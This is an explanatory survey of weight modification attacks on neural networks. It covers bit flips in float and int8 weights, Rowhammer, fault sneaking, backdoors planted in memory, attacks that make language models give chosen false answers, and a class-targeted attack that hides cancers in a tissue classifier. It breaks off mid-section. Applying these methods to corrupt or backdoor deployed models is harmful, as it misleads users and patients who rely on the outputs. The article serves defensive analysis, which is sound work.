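# Weight modification attacks on neural networks, and what their variants teach defenders

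## What a weight modification attack is

A weight modification attack alters a trained neural network's behaviour by deliberately changing its stored parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The change can be as small as one bit, and the attacker leaves the program and the inputs alone. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, at first on small image classifiers and more recently on large language models.

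A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of many simple units, or neurons. A neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with one more learned number (the bias, b), and puts the sum through a fixed function g:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for g is the rectifier, or ReLU, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A training algorithm sets the weights by running labelled examples through the network, measuring the error with a loss function, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction for each weight, and how steeply the loss changes with it. Attackers also use the gradient, because it shows which weights the loss is most sensitive to, and changing those weights can damage the network. "Weights",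 used loosely, also includes the biases and the values of normalisation layers.

After training, the developer saves the weights to a file, and the machine that serves the model loads them into memory. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Terminal Brain Damage* that the loaded weights stay constant in normal operation. Any change to them while the model is running is therefore a fault or an attack.

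### How it differs from altering inputs or training data

In a weight modification attack, the attacker edits a model's weights directly, without needing its input or training set. The better-known attacks on machine learning work on data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), describes two of them. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples in the training set so that training produces bad behaviour.

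A weight modification attack persists across inputs, unlike an attack on a single input. Stickers on a road sign can fool a classifier about that sign, but it will still classify the next clean sign correctly. A changed weight takes part in the computation for every later input. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) makes this point central to its account of the threat. Checking or cleaning the inputs doesn't help, since nothing is wrong with them.

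*Optimized Parameter Search Approach for Weight Modification Attack Targeting Deep Learning Models* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2022) calls parameter attacks more general than evasion because evasion yields one malicious sample, whereas a parameter attack can cause errors on a whole subset of inputs. This slightly overstates the difference, since NIST also describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when an attacker adds them to most images. However, the attacker has to add the pattern to each image, but needs to change a weight only once. Changing a weight also affects inputs that the attacker would rather leave alone, and much of the work in later attacks goes into limiting that side effect.

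A change to the weights survives every restart if it is made in the saved file, but a change made only to the copy in memory lasts until the machine next loads a clean file.

NIST's closest category is model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. But NIST places model poisoning mainly in the training stage. Its two typical settings are federated learning, where many clients send partial updates to a shared model, and the supply chain, where a supplier tampers with the model before delivery. A bit flipped in a server's memory months after training doesn't fit either setting well. NIST also leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, which may partly explain why much of the work on this subject comes from hardware security groups.

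### How one bit changes a number

A full-precision network keeps each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number (float32), with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. For ordinary values the rule is

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends heavily on which bit is flipped. A weight of 0.5, which is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 to 1 makes the stored exponent 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any ordinary weight smaller than 1 in size, as most trained weights are, has a leading exponent bit of 0, and setting that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. In an example from Hong and colleagues, this flip turns 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, while flipping a bit they chose from the mantissa changes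 it by less than one part in ten thousand.

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store each weight as a small integer, usually of 8 bits (int8), which a scale factor converts back to a real value. In the usual signed format, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven have their normal positive values, so 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. At a scale of 0.01, this changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23.

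That weight might belong to a ReLU neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, a second weight of 0.30 and no bias. Before the flip, the weighted sum is 0.35, and the neuron outputs 0.35. After the flip, the sum is −0.93, so the neuron outputs zero.

| Format | Weight before | Bit flipped | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| float32 | 0.5 | highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
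| float32 | 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| float32 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| int8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest bit | 0.04 |
| int8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | sign bit | −1.23 |

The two 16-bit formats in the table are common in large language models. Bfloat16 has the same weakness as float32 because it also has eight exponent bits. Float16 has only five, so its worst case is milder, but 32,768 is still far too large for a weight.

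Quantisation caps the damage per flip. With int8, no single flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps, roughly half the range that the format can express. Duan and colleagues use a variant with unsigned codes from 0 to 255, where

code = round((w − w_min) / Δ), with Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 255

and the cap is the same, since the top bit is again worth 128 steps. Rakin (2022), in *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, gives this limited range as the reason why quantised networks stand up better to single-bit corruption. When he flipped 100 random bits in a quantised ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, he saw no observable loss of accuracy. Random damage, that is. An attacker who can choose the bits is a different matter, and that choice depends on access and knowledge.

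### Where the attacker acts

The first place an attacker can change weights is the stored file, before anyone loads it. Models travel through public repositories, cloud storage, container images and automated delivery pipelines, and Duan and colleagues say someone could swap in altered parameters at any of these points. An attacker with write access to the file faces few physical constraints and can change one weight or all of them, by any amount the format can hold. But the defender can check the file when the machine loads it, because it should match a known original.

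The second place an attacker can change weights is in memory, while the model runs. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists main memory (DRAM) and the faster SRAM or cache on the chip as possible locations. A check at loading time can't detect changes made there later, so Duan and colleagues put in-memory tampering outside the scope of their defence. An attacker in memory avoids that check but can change much less. Physical faults alter only a few bits, and the hardware strongly influences which ones.

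Laser injection, voltage manipulation and clock glitching can all cause such faults, but *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) notes that they generally require physical access to the device. Rowhammer doesn't, and it was the most common method in the survey's count of recent articles on bit-flip attacks, appearing in 45.5% of them.

Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows. Kim and colleagues described it in 2014. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and must be refreshed regularly. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, heavy activity in one row began to drain charge from its neighbours before the next refresh. The attacker needs no special equipment or administrator rights, only the ability to run a program on the machine that holds the victim's data. In a cloud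 service, that may mean renting a virtual machine on the same computer. The attacker can't flip any bit at will, because only a small fraction of cells are susceptible, and *ROBBIN* (2026) stresses that manufacturing variations make this set differ considerably from chip to chip. The survey suggests assuming about one usable flip per page of memory (typically 4 kilobytes). Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair a small number of flips, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports practical Rowhammer attacks on the memory of graphics processors, where many networks now run.

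### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients and test the whole attack on a private copy. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker knows only some of them.

NIST's definition of white-box includes access to the training data, so it classes an attacker who has the weights but not the data as grey-box. Papers on bit flips mostly ignore this distinction and use the labels more loosely. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, assumes white-box access to the architecture and parameters, plus a small set of samples for computing gradients, and states that the attacker does not need the training data. *Invisible Hands* (2025) assumes less access. Its grey-box attacker uses any public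 dataset and a public language model with the same architecture as the victim to choose which weights to attack, then targets the same positions in the deployed model.

Seeing a model's weights also helps an attacker little without control over which bits flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a "blind" one, who can't control where the flip lands. Their blind attacker gains no significant advantage from seeing the weights. Blind attacks can still succeed against the float32 models they studied, because so many of those weights contain a bit that does serious harm when flipped. Such attacks are much less likely to succeed against quantised weights, as Rakin's 100 random flips suggest.

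The white-box assumption is realistic for a model that anyone can download. It is harder to justify for a private model, although Rakin's thesis also covers ways of stealing weights through the same memory flaws. The usual justification is that it tests a system against the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence as well as the model.

### Three goals

The survey states the goals as optimisation problems, simplified below. W′ stands for the modified weights, f(x; W′) for the network's output on input x, t for the right answer, and L for a loss that grows as the output gets further from the answer it is compared with.

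An untargeted attack aims at general failure. The attacker picks the changes that

maximise L(f(x; W′), t) over ordinary inputs

until, in the ideal case for the attacker, the network does no better than guessing. This is sabotage, and the operator is likely to notice it soon.

A targeted attack produces chosen errors. For inputs in some target set, the attacker wants a wrong answer q; everywhere else, the right answer should survive:

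minimise L(f(x; W′), q) for targeted x, plus L(f(x; W′), t) for all other x

The target might be one photograph or every image of one class. In a language model, it might be a particular question. TFL's attacker wants the model to give a specific false answer to that question while still answering unrelated questions correctly. Keeping the other outputs correct makes the attack hard to notice, but also harder to carry out.

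A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image:

minimise L(f(x; W′), t) + L(f(x with trigger; W′), q)

Attackers have traditionally planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. ROBBIN describes a newer method, in which the attacker corrupts the parameters in memory after deployment and so avoids the defences that screen the training data or inspect the finished model. The attacker still has to get the trigger into an input later, so a backdoor is the only one of the three goals that requires control of both the weights and the inputs.

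The metric depends on the attack's goal. For untargeted attacks, researchers report the accuracy that remains. For the other two, they report an attack success rate and the accuracy on everything else. Papers define the success rate differently, so two attacks with a 90% rate may have achieved quite different things. Duan and colleagues count the share of originally correct samples that the model gets wrong in any way after the attack, while in Rakin's targeted experiments an input counts only if the model assigns it to the attacker's chosen class.

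### Three kinds of change

Attacks also differ in the shape of the edit. Duan and colleagues sort parameter attacks into sparse, continuous and structured, and built a defence named PARDEF against all three types. Let δᵢ be the change to weight i, and δ the full list of changes.

A sparse attack alters a few weights and may alter them a lot. Its budget is the L0 norm, a plain count:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of weights with δᵢ ≠ 0

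A continuous attack spreads small changes over many weights. Here the budget limits either the overall size of the change, with the L2 norm, or the largest change to any one weight, with the L-infinity norm:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

An attack can be large by one of these measures and small by another. In a network of a million weights, changing a single weight by 1 gives an L0, L2 and L-infinity of 1 each. Adding 0.001 to every weight also gives an L2 of 1, but an L0 of a million and an L-infinity of only 0.001.

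A structured attack changes weights in groups that belong together, such as a whole channel or a whole layer. (A channel is the output of one filter in an image network. A filter that spans 3 × 3 pixels over 64 input channels has 576 weights.) Duan and colleagues describe this class in words. One natural way to write its budget is to count the groups that contain any change:

‖δ‖₀,group = the number of groups G with δᵢ ≠ 0 for at least one i in G

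Rewriting one such filter would score 1 on this count and as much as 576 on the ordinary L0.

The classes overlap. The 2022 attack of Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues, which adds limited noise to selected weights in one layer, caps both the number of weights changed and the size of each change. The norms measure the distance between two sets of weights, not the effort needed to get from one to the other. The flip that turned 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ is about the largest L2 change that float32 allows, yet an attacker only has to change one bit in memory. The million changes of 0.001 add up to a much smaller L2 change, but nobody could plausibly make them with Rowhammer, so they realistically require access to the file. They aren't possible in int8 at a scale of 0.01, because the smallest step is 0.01 and anything under half a step rounds away. The kind of change, the point of access and the number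 format therefore constrain one another, and a defence designed for one combination may do little against another.

### The claim to be tested

Researchers who publish attacks usually justify them as useful to defenders. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues write in their abstract that analysing the different approaches to weight modification "helps understand how to defend against such a vulnerability". They don't argue for this claim, and their paper contains a new attack but no new defence.

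The weak form of the claim is nearly impossible to deny, since anyone who knows that flipping the top exponent bit is dangerous knows to protect that bit. The stronger form is that studying one variant leads to defences that still work against the next, including variants whose designers know about the defence. There is some reason to doubt the stronger form, because NIST describes a history of defences against evasion attacks that researchers tested against weak adversaries and that stronger attacks then broke. Whether defences against weight modification have followed the same pattern depends on what each attack revealed, what defenders built in response, and how long those defences worked.

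## The first fault injection attacks, 2017 to 2019

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first two attacks of this kind. The single bias attack changes one number. The gradient descent attack changes many weights in one layer to make the network misclassify one chosen input, while trying to preserve its classification of other inputs. The term "fault injection" comes from hardware security, where it means disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly. But according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021), Liu and colleagues only simulated the changes in software. They mentioned lasers and Rowhammer as possible ways to make them but tested neither.

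### The single bias attack

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. No rectifier follows this layer, so adding 4 to the bias of one class adds exactly 4 to its logit. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) credits Liu and colleagues with observing that some parameters control the output linearly in this way.

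Suppose a network sorts photos into cats, dogs and birds, and an attacker wants it to label one photo of a cat as a bird. The bird logit for that photo is 3.5 lower than the cat logit, so the attacker adds 4 to the bird bias.

| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit | Bird logit before | Bird logit after | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen cat | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | cat | bird |
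| A dog | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | dog | bird |
| A very clear dog | 0.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | dog | dog |
| A bird | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | bird | bird |

The network adds the bias whatever the input is, so every photograph gets 4 extra points for "bird". The odds of "bird" against any other class go up by a factor of e⁴, about 55. The network now classifies the cat and the first dog as "bird". The dog's lead over "bird" was only 2, so even the minimum change needed for the cat, just over 3.5, would have misclassified the dog too. Adding more than 6 would make the network classify all four photographs as "bird". With ten equally common classes, a large enough change reduces accuracy to 10%, because the network labels every input "bird".

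Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues point out that because the change doesn't depend on the input, an attacker can apply it in real time without analysing the data first. The damage is easy to see, though, so *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the attack as suitable when stealth isn't necessary.

The attacker can also pick a bias in a hidden layer, but Dumont and colleagues note that this works only in networks with ReLU and takes a severe change. A neuron in the last hidden layer affects the bird logit through a single weight. If that weight is 0.1, the attacker has to raise the neuron's output by 40 to add 4 to the logit, which also changes the logits of the other classes. A ReLU can produce that increase, but a sigmoid, an older alternative, can't because its output never exceeds 1.

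A defender can stop the easiest form of the attack by keeping a second copy of the output biases. This takes almost no memory, since a ten-class network has only ten of them, but it leaves the hidden biases and all the weights as vulnerable as before.

### The gradient descent attack

The second attack of Liu and colleagues starts from one input and one wrong answer. It computes how the probability of that answer changes with each weight in a layer and moves the weights in the direction that raises it, until the network gives the wrong answer. This alters far too many weights to be practical, so a compression step follows. The attacker sets the smallest change back to zero, checks that the input still goes wrong, and repeats. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) credits the layer-by-layer search and this compression with making the attack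 stealthier and more efficient than the single bias attack. (The 2022 attack of Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues is a descendant that aims at whole groups of similar images.)

Dumont and colleagues say that even after compression, an attack must modify on the order of 1,000 weights, depending heavily on the layer. They add that a typical ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, still takes hundreds of faults. The other dataset in these experiments, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits.

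Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), who propose a competing attack in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, report that using Liu and colleagues' method to make a network misclassify one image lowers its accuracy by at least 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10. They don't say which of Liu and colleagues' two attacks they mean. On a test set of 10,000 digits, a drop of 3.86 points is 386 additional errors.

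### Fault sneaking

Zhao and colleagues wrote the attacker's wishes down as a single optimisation problem. The attacker has R images with known correct labels. The first S of them should receive wrong labels of the attacker's choice, possibly a different one for each image, and the other R − S should keep their correct labels. With W for the original parameters and δ for the changes, the attacker solves

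minimise D(δ) + G(W + δ)

where D(δ) is either ‖δ‖₀, the number of parameters changed, or ‖δ‖₂, the overall size of the change. G measures how far the R images are from the labels the attacker wants them to have:

G = Σᵢ cᵢ · max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of the wanted class, 0)

The wanted class is the attacker's target for the first S images and the correct label for the rest. The constants cᵢ set how much each image matters relative to D. In the example above, the term for the chosen cat image starts at 5.0 − 1.5 = 3.5 and reaches zero when the "bird" score equals the "cat" score. Raising the "bird" score further would not reduce the term, which is one reason this attack does less damage than crudely changing a bias.

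The difficulty lies in the count. ‖δ‖₀ jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient, and G depends on all the parameters at once. Zhao and colleagues get round this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique from the 1970s that splits a problem into parts and makes the partial solutions agree. D gets its own copy of the changes, called z, while G keeps δ. A third list, s, accumulates the disagreement between them, and a constant ρ sets how strongly they pull on each other. Each round has three steps:

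1. Choose z to minimise D(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − δ + s‖².
2. Choose δ to minimise G(W + δ) + (ρ/2)‖z − δ + s‖².
3. Replace s with s + z − δ.

The first step is easy because it treats every parameter separately. Write v for an entry of δ − s. Keeping it adds 1 to the objective, and setting it to zero adds (ρ/2)v², so the attacker keeps it if v² > 2/ρ. With ρ = 200, the threshold for |v| is 0.1, so a proposed change of 0.3 is kept and one of 0.05 is set to zero. When D is the L2 norm, this step instead shrinks all the entries by a common factor. In the second step, Zhao and colleagues replace G with a straight-line approximation at the current point, plus a penalty for moving far from it, which also has an exact solution. The rounds continue until z and δ agree.

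They tested the attack on two networks with the same architecture, one for each dataset. Both end in fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron of the layer before. On MNIST, the number of parameters they had to change depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer attacked | Parameters in the layer | Changed for 1 image | Changed for 4 images | Changed for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
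| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last fully connected | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

These runs did not require any other images to keep their labels. When nine more images had to keep theirs, the number of last-layer parameters that had to change to cause one error rose from 222 to 1,026, about half the layer. Minimising the L2 size of the change instead of the number of parameters changed 1,431 parameters, but the L2 change was less than half as large. The attacker therefore has to choose between changing fewer parameters and making a smaller overall change.

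Zhao and colleagues also tried changing only the biases of the last layer. Two bias changes were enough to get one image misclassified and four were enough for two images, but they couldn't get four images misclassified at once. Suppose the attacker wants one cat photo classified as a dog and another as a bird. Any change to the biases shifts the gap between the "dog" and "bird" scores by the same amount for both photos, so the attack can work only if the model already scored "dog" higher relative to "bird" for the first photo than for the second. Each additional image adds similar conditions, which soon contradict each other. Changing weights avoids this problem because their effect depends on the input.

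How stealthy the attack is depends on R. Before the attack, the networks had 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 79.5% on CIFAR-10. Afterwards they had:

| Images in the attacker's list (R) | MNIST, 1 error | MNIST, 16 errors sought | CIFAR-10, 1 error | CIFAR-10, 16 errors sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

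The bottom row shows the headline result, a loss of only 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. With 200 images, the loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.2 points, three times what Zhao and colleagues report for the older method. Under their threat model, the attacker doesn't have the training or test data and so would have to find several hundred labelled images of the same kind elsewhere. That is easy for digits but perhaps not for a private system's inputs.

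Whatever values Zhao and colleagues set for S and R, only about ten images ended up with the chosen wrong labels. They call this limit the network's tolerance for sneaking faults. It applies to changes to the last layer, which has just 2,010 parameters, and they didn't establish a limit for the larger layers.

The weakest part of the threat model is its assumption about hardware. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can set any parameter to any valid value because lasers and Rowhammer can flip chosen bits. In float32, though, 2,010 parameters take up about 8 kilobytes, or two to three pages of memory, and at roughly one usable Rowhammer flip per page, the attacker gets two or three flips. Changing two biases was enough to misclassify one image when no other classifications had to be preserved, but the flips would have to land in the 40 bytes that hold the ten biases. When the attack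 had to keep the classifications of nine other images unchanged, it changed 1,026 parameters. An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't face these limits. As a memory attack, the stealthy version was never very plausible. Guarding the last layer would make it less so, since causing even a single error, with no other images to preserve, took 24 times as many changes in the layer before.

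### Bounds on small changes

Two groups responded by asking how much change a network can provably withstand. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, take one input x with correct class c and allow every weight in a layer to move by up to ε in either direction. They look for the largest ε at which the correct class is still bound to win:

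min over all allowed W′ of [f_c(x; W′) − max_{j≠c} f_j(x; W′)] > 0

Here f_j is the logit of class j. No efficient algorithm finds the exact answer, so they compute a safe underestimate. They bound each ReLU between two straight lines and carry these bounds forward through the network to get a lower bound on the correct class's logit and an upper bound on every other logit. Then they adjust ε until the lower bound is just above the largest upper bound.

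The guarantee applies only to that input. No combination of changes within ε can alter the network's answer to it, even if the attacker changes every weight in the layer at once. Weng and colleagues also extend the method to several layers, where changes in one layer interact with changes in the next.

They then compared the certified ε with the largest change to any weight that fault sneaking actually made, in a network of ten fully connected layers. On MNIST:

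| Layer attacked | Certified ε | Largest change in the attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | about 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | about 170 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | about 9 |

The attack is outside the certified region in every row and on the three other datasets tested, so the certificates, though correct, would not have stopped any of these attacks.

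Weng and colleagues read the falling values as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but acknowledge that their approximation gets looser the more layers it crosses. That looseness seems to explain most of the fall, since the certified ε drops about 4,000-fold between layer 10 and layer 7, while the change the attack needed drops by less than half. The remaining effect is real, and it runs opposite to the counts in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, where the last layer needed by far the fewest changes. The networks differ, but the two results are compatible, because an attacker may need smaller changes in an earlier layer but more of them. Ranking layers by the size of change they tolerate would therefore lead a defender to guard the early ones, but if the concern is Rowhammer, where the number of changes is what limits the attacker, the defender should start with the last layers.

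The certificates did help with quantisation, which moves nearly every weight by a small amount, the kind of change that ε describes. When Weng and colleagues kept the rounding within limits taken from the certified values, test accuracy on a set of house-number photographs improved by around 10%.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive a formula for the margin, the lead of one class over another. For changes of up to ε to the weights of the last layer,

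change in margin ≤ 2ε‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute outputs of the layer before. Each logit can move by at most ε times that sum, and the worst case is that the leader falls while the rival rises. If the outputs behind the cat photograph add up to 20, the margin can shift by at most 40ε. The cat leads its nearest rival, "dog", by 3.0, so the answer is safe for any ε below 0.075. A change in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, and the formula multiplies in a factor for the most that each of them can amplify it.

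Tsai and colleagues use the bound for training. Networks are usually hardened against altered inputs by searching for the worst input and then adjusting the weights to handle it. When the weights themselves are altered, both steps change the same numbers and interfere with each other. Tsai and colleagues replace the search by including the bound in the loss function, which steers training towards networks that are less harmed by small weight changes. They report better robustness, but only against weight changes within a size limit.

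An attacker can exceed such a limit by flipping one high bit. At a scale of 0.01, flipping the sign bit of an int8 weight moves it by 1.28. With ε = 1.28, Tsai and colleagues' formula bounds the shift in the margin at 51.2, which is far larger than the lead of 3.0, so it no longer guarantees the answer. The bound is this large because the formula treats every weight in the layer as if it could move by 1.28, when only one did. Weng and colleagues' regions have the same problem. Neither bound shows that the answer will be wrong, either. If the altered weight multiplies the output of a neuron that outputs zero for this photograph, the change has no effect.

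A bound on the number of changed weights would be more useful here. Changing one weight in the last layer shifts one logit by the size of the change times the output of the neuron feeding that weight. A change of 1.28 shifts the logit by 2.56 if the neuron outputs 2, which leaves "cat" as the top class, but by 3.84 if it outputs 3, which may not. Such a bound works only because int8 limits how much a weight can change. In float32, one flip can produce a weight of around 10³⁸, which no realistic margin can absorb, so a bound on small changes gives no useful guarantee against the most dangerous single flips.

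### Random switching

Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, propose a defence that doesn't depend on the size of a change. They divide a network into blocks and replace each block with several parallel channels that have the same structure but different weights. For every input, a switcher randomly picks one channel in each block. Wang and colleagues train each path through the channels to perform about as well as the original network, which avoids much of the accuracy loss of older randomised defences that dropped neurons or added noise.

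Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues list this among the defences against weight modification, but they go too far in saying that it makes such attacks unfeasible. The method comes with no bound, and only experiments support the claim that it resists adaptive attacks. It should help a good deal against fault sneaking, because that attack tunes its changes to the exact values coming from the previous layer. With three blocks of five channels, those values can come from 25 different paths into the last block. The single bias attack doesn't depend on those values, so an attacker who raises one output bias in one of the five final channels still affects about a fifth of the answers. Raising it in all five restores the original attack and takes five changes.

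## A 2022 attack on one class of medical images

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues target a whole group of similar images, whereas fault sneaking handles each image on the attacker's list separately, whether or not the images are related. They expect similar inputs to activate the same neurons, so some weights should strongly affect the network's output for one group and barely affect it for others. By changing only those weights, an attacker could in principle make the network fail on the whole group without disturbing its output for other images.

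### Choosing the weights

The attacker first groups the inputs, most simply by class, though a group can also be a cluster of similar images within a class. The attacker then picks a layer by hand and measures how strongly the prediction responds to each neuron that feeds that layer. This measure is a gradient with respect to the layer's inputs. Evasion attacks use the same kind of gradient to find which pixels to alter, whereas Liu and colleagues used the gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker averages the absolute value of the input gradient over all the images in a group to get each input neuron's importance to that group.

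For each group, the attacker keeps the most important input neurons and, for each of those, the weights with the largest absolute values. Any weight that ends up on more than one group's list is discarded. A made-up layer with four input neurons shows the procedure:

| Input neuron | Importance to class 0 | Importance to class 1 | Its largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
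| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Suppose the attacker keeps two neurons per class and one weight per neuron. The list for class 0 contains the weights from A and B, and the list for class 1 contains those from B and C. B's weight is on both lists, so the attacker drops it, leaving one weight for each class. D has the largest weight, but neither class relies on D.

A weight's size doesn't depend on the image, so a neuron on both lists contributes the same weights to each and drops out entirely. A weight that "matters only to class 0" is therefore a large weight attached to a neuron that matters only to class 0, and the method doesn't test the importance of individual weights.

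### Adding and subtracting noise

The attacker then changes the chosen weights in small steps of size ε, in one of two ways. With g for the gradient,

adding, on the target group's weights: w ← w + ε · sign(g)

subtracting, on the other groups' weights: w ← w − ε · sign(g)

The reasoning is that training subtracts the gradient, so subtracting more of it should strengthen a weight's contribution to its own group, and adding it back should undo some of what the network learned.

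Suppose an attacker targets cats in a network that sorts cats, dogs and birds. Adding weakens the weights that matter to cats, so the network misclassifies them. Dogs and birds should be mostly unaffected because the attacker has excluded the shared weights. Subtracting strengthens the weights for dogs and for birds, which makes the network more likely to label cats as either. But it can also make the network more likely to label some dogs as birds and some birds as dogs. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues therefore expect subtracting to be less controlled.

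The analogy with training is loose. Training uses the gradient with respect to each weight, which can have the opposite sign to the gradient with respect to the input that the weight multiplies. Averaging absolute values also discards the signs, and the paper doesn't explain how to recover them for this step, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

### The breast tissue experiment

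Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues attached a small fully connected classifier to the convolutional part of VGG16, a standard image network, pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They trained the combined network to recognise invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common form of breast cancer, in a public set of 277,524 tissue images of 50 × 50 pixels. Of these, 198,738 show no cancer (class 0) and 78,786 show cancer (class 1). They used 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing.

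VGG16 reduces each image to 512 numbers, which feed a layer of 256 neurons. The researchers attacked this layer, which has 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights. They used 1,000 test images per class that the network classified correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100%. They tried limits on the number of changed weights from 26 to 14,400, or 11% of the layer, and always applied 500 steps of 0.01.

| Class attacked | Better method | Weights changed | Accuracy on that class | Accuracy on the other class |
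|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cancer) | adding | class 0's | 2.7% | 100% |
| 1 (cancer) | subtracting | class 0's | 0% | 100% |

The second attack makes the network miss every cancer in the sample. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues suggest that class 1 was easier to attack because the network classifies class 0 better, although the gap is only 27 images out of 1,000.

Subtracting did not harm the other class here, but the experiment couldn't have revealed the predicted side effect. With two classes, subtracting could strengthen only one other class, and the model already classified its images correctly.

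Both of the better attacks changed class 0's weights, in one direction to make class 0 fail and in the other to make class 1 fail. This makes sense in a two-class network because the two probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other equally. For any single image, the gradients of the two probabilities have opposite signs but the same absolute values, so the importance rankings can differ between the classes only because their images differ.

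### Why two classes are too few

When accuracy falls to 0% on class 1 and stays at 100% on class 0, the network labels all 2,000 images "no cancer". In the other attack, it labels 1,973 of the 2,000 "cancer". A network that gave every image the same answer would score about the same, and the single bias attack of Liu and colleagues can produce such a network by changing one number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the attack singles out one class or pushes every image towards the other class.

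Adding a third class would separate these possibilities, because the network would still have to tell the two remaining classes apart. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a much harder test, in which 27 bit flips made a network label every "hen" as a "goose" while it kept 59.35% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues call comparison with earlier attacks "complicated" because the methods share only one step. That isn't a good reason, since they could have run any of the attacks on the same network and compared the damage and the number of changes. They also say that Rakin and colleagues' attack doesn't use the gradient, though they describe how it does a few paragraphs earlier. In the journal's published reviews of Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues' paper, three of the four reviewers asked for a comparison with other methods. One of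 them called the attack and its results "not surprising" and objected to the single dataset. The published version still has one dataset and no experimental comparison.

### The selectivity score

To choose among settings, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues score each attack by

R = (1 + Σ_{i≠n} rᵢ − rₙ) / (t + 1)

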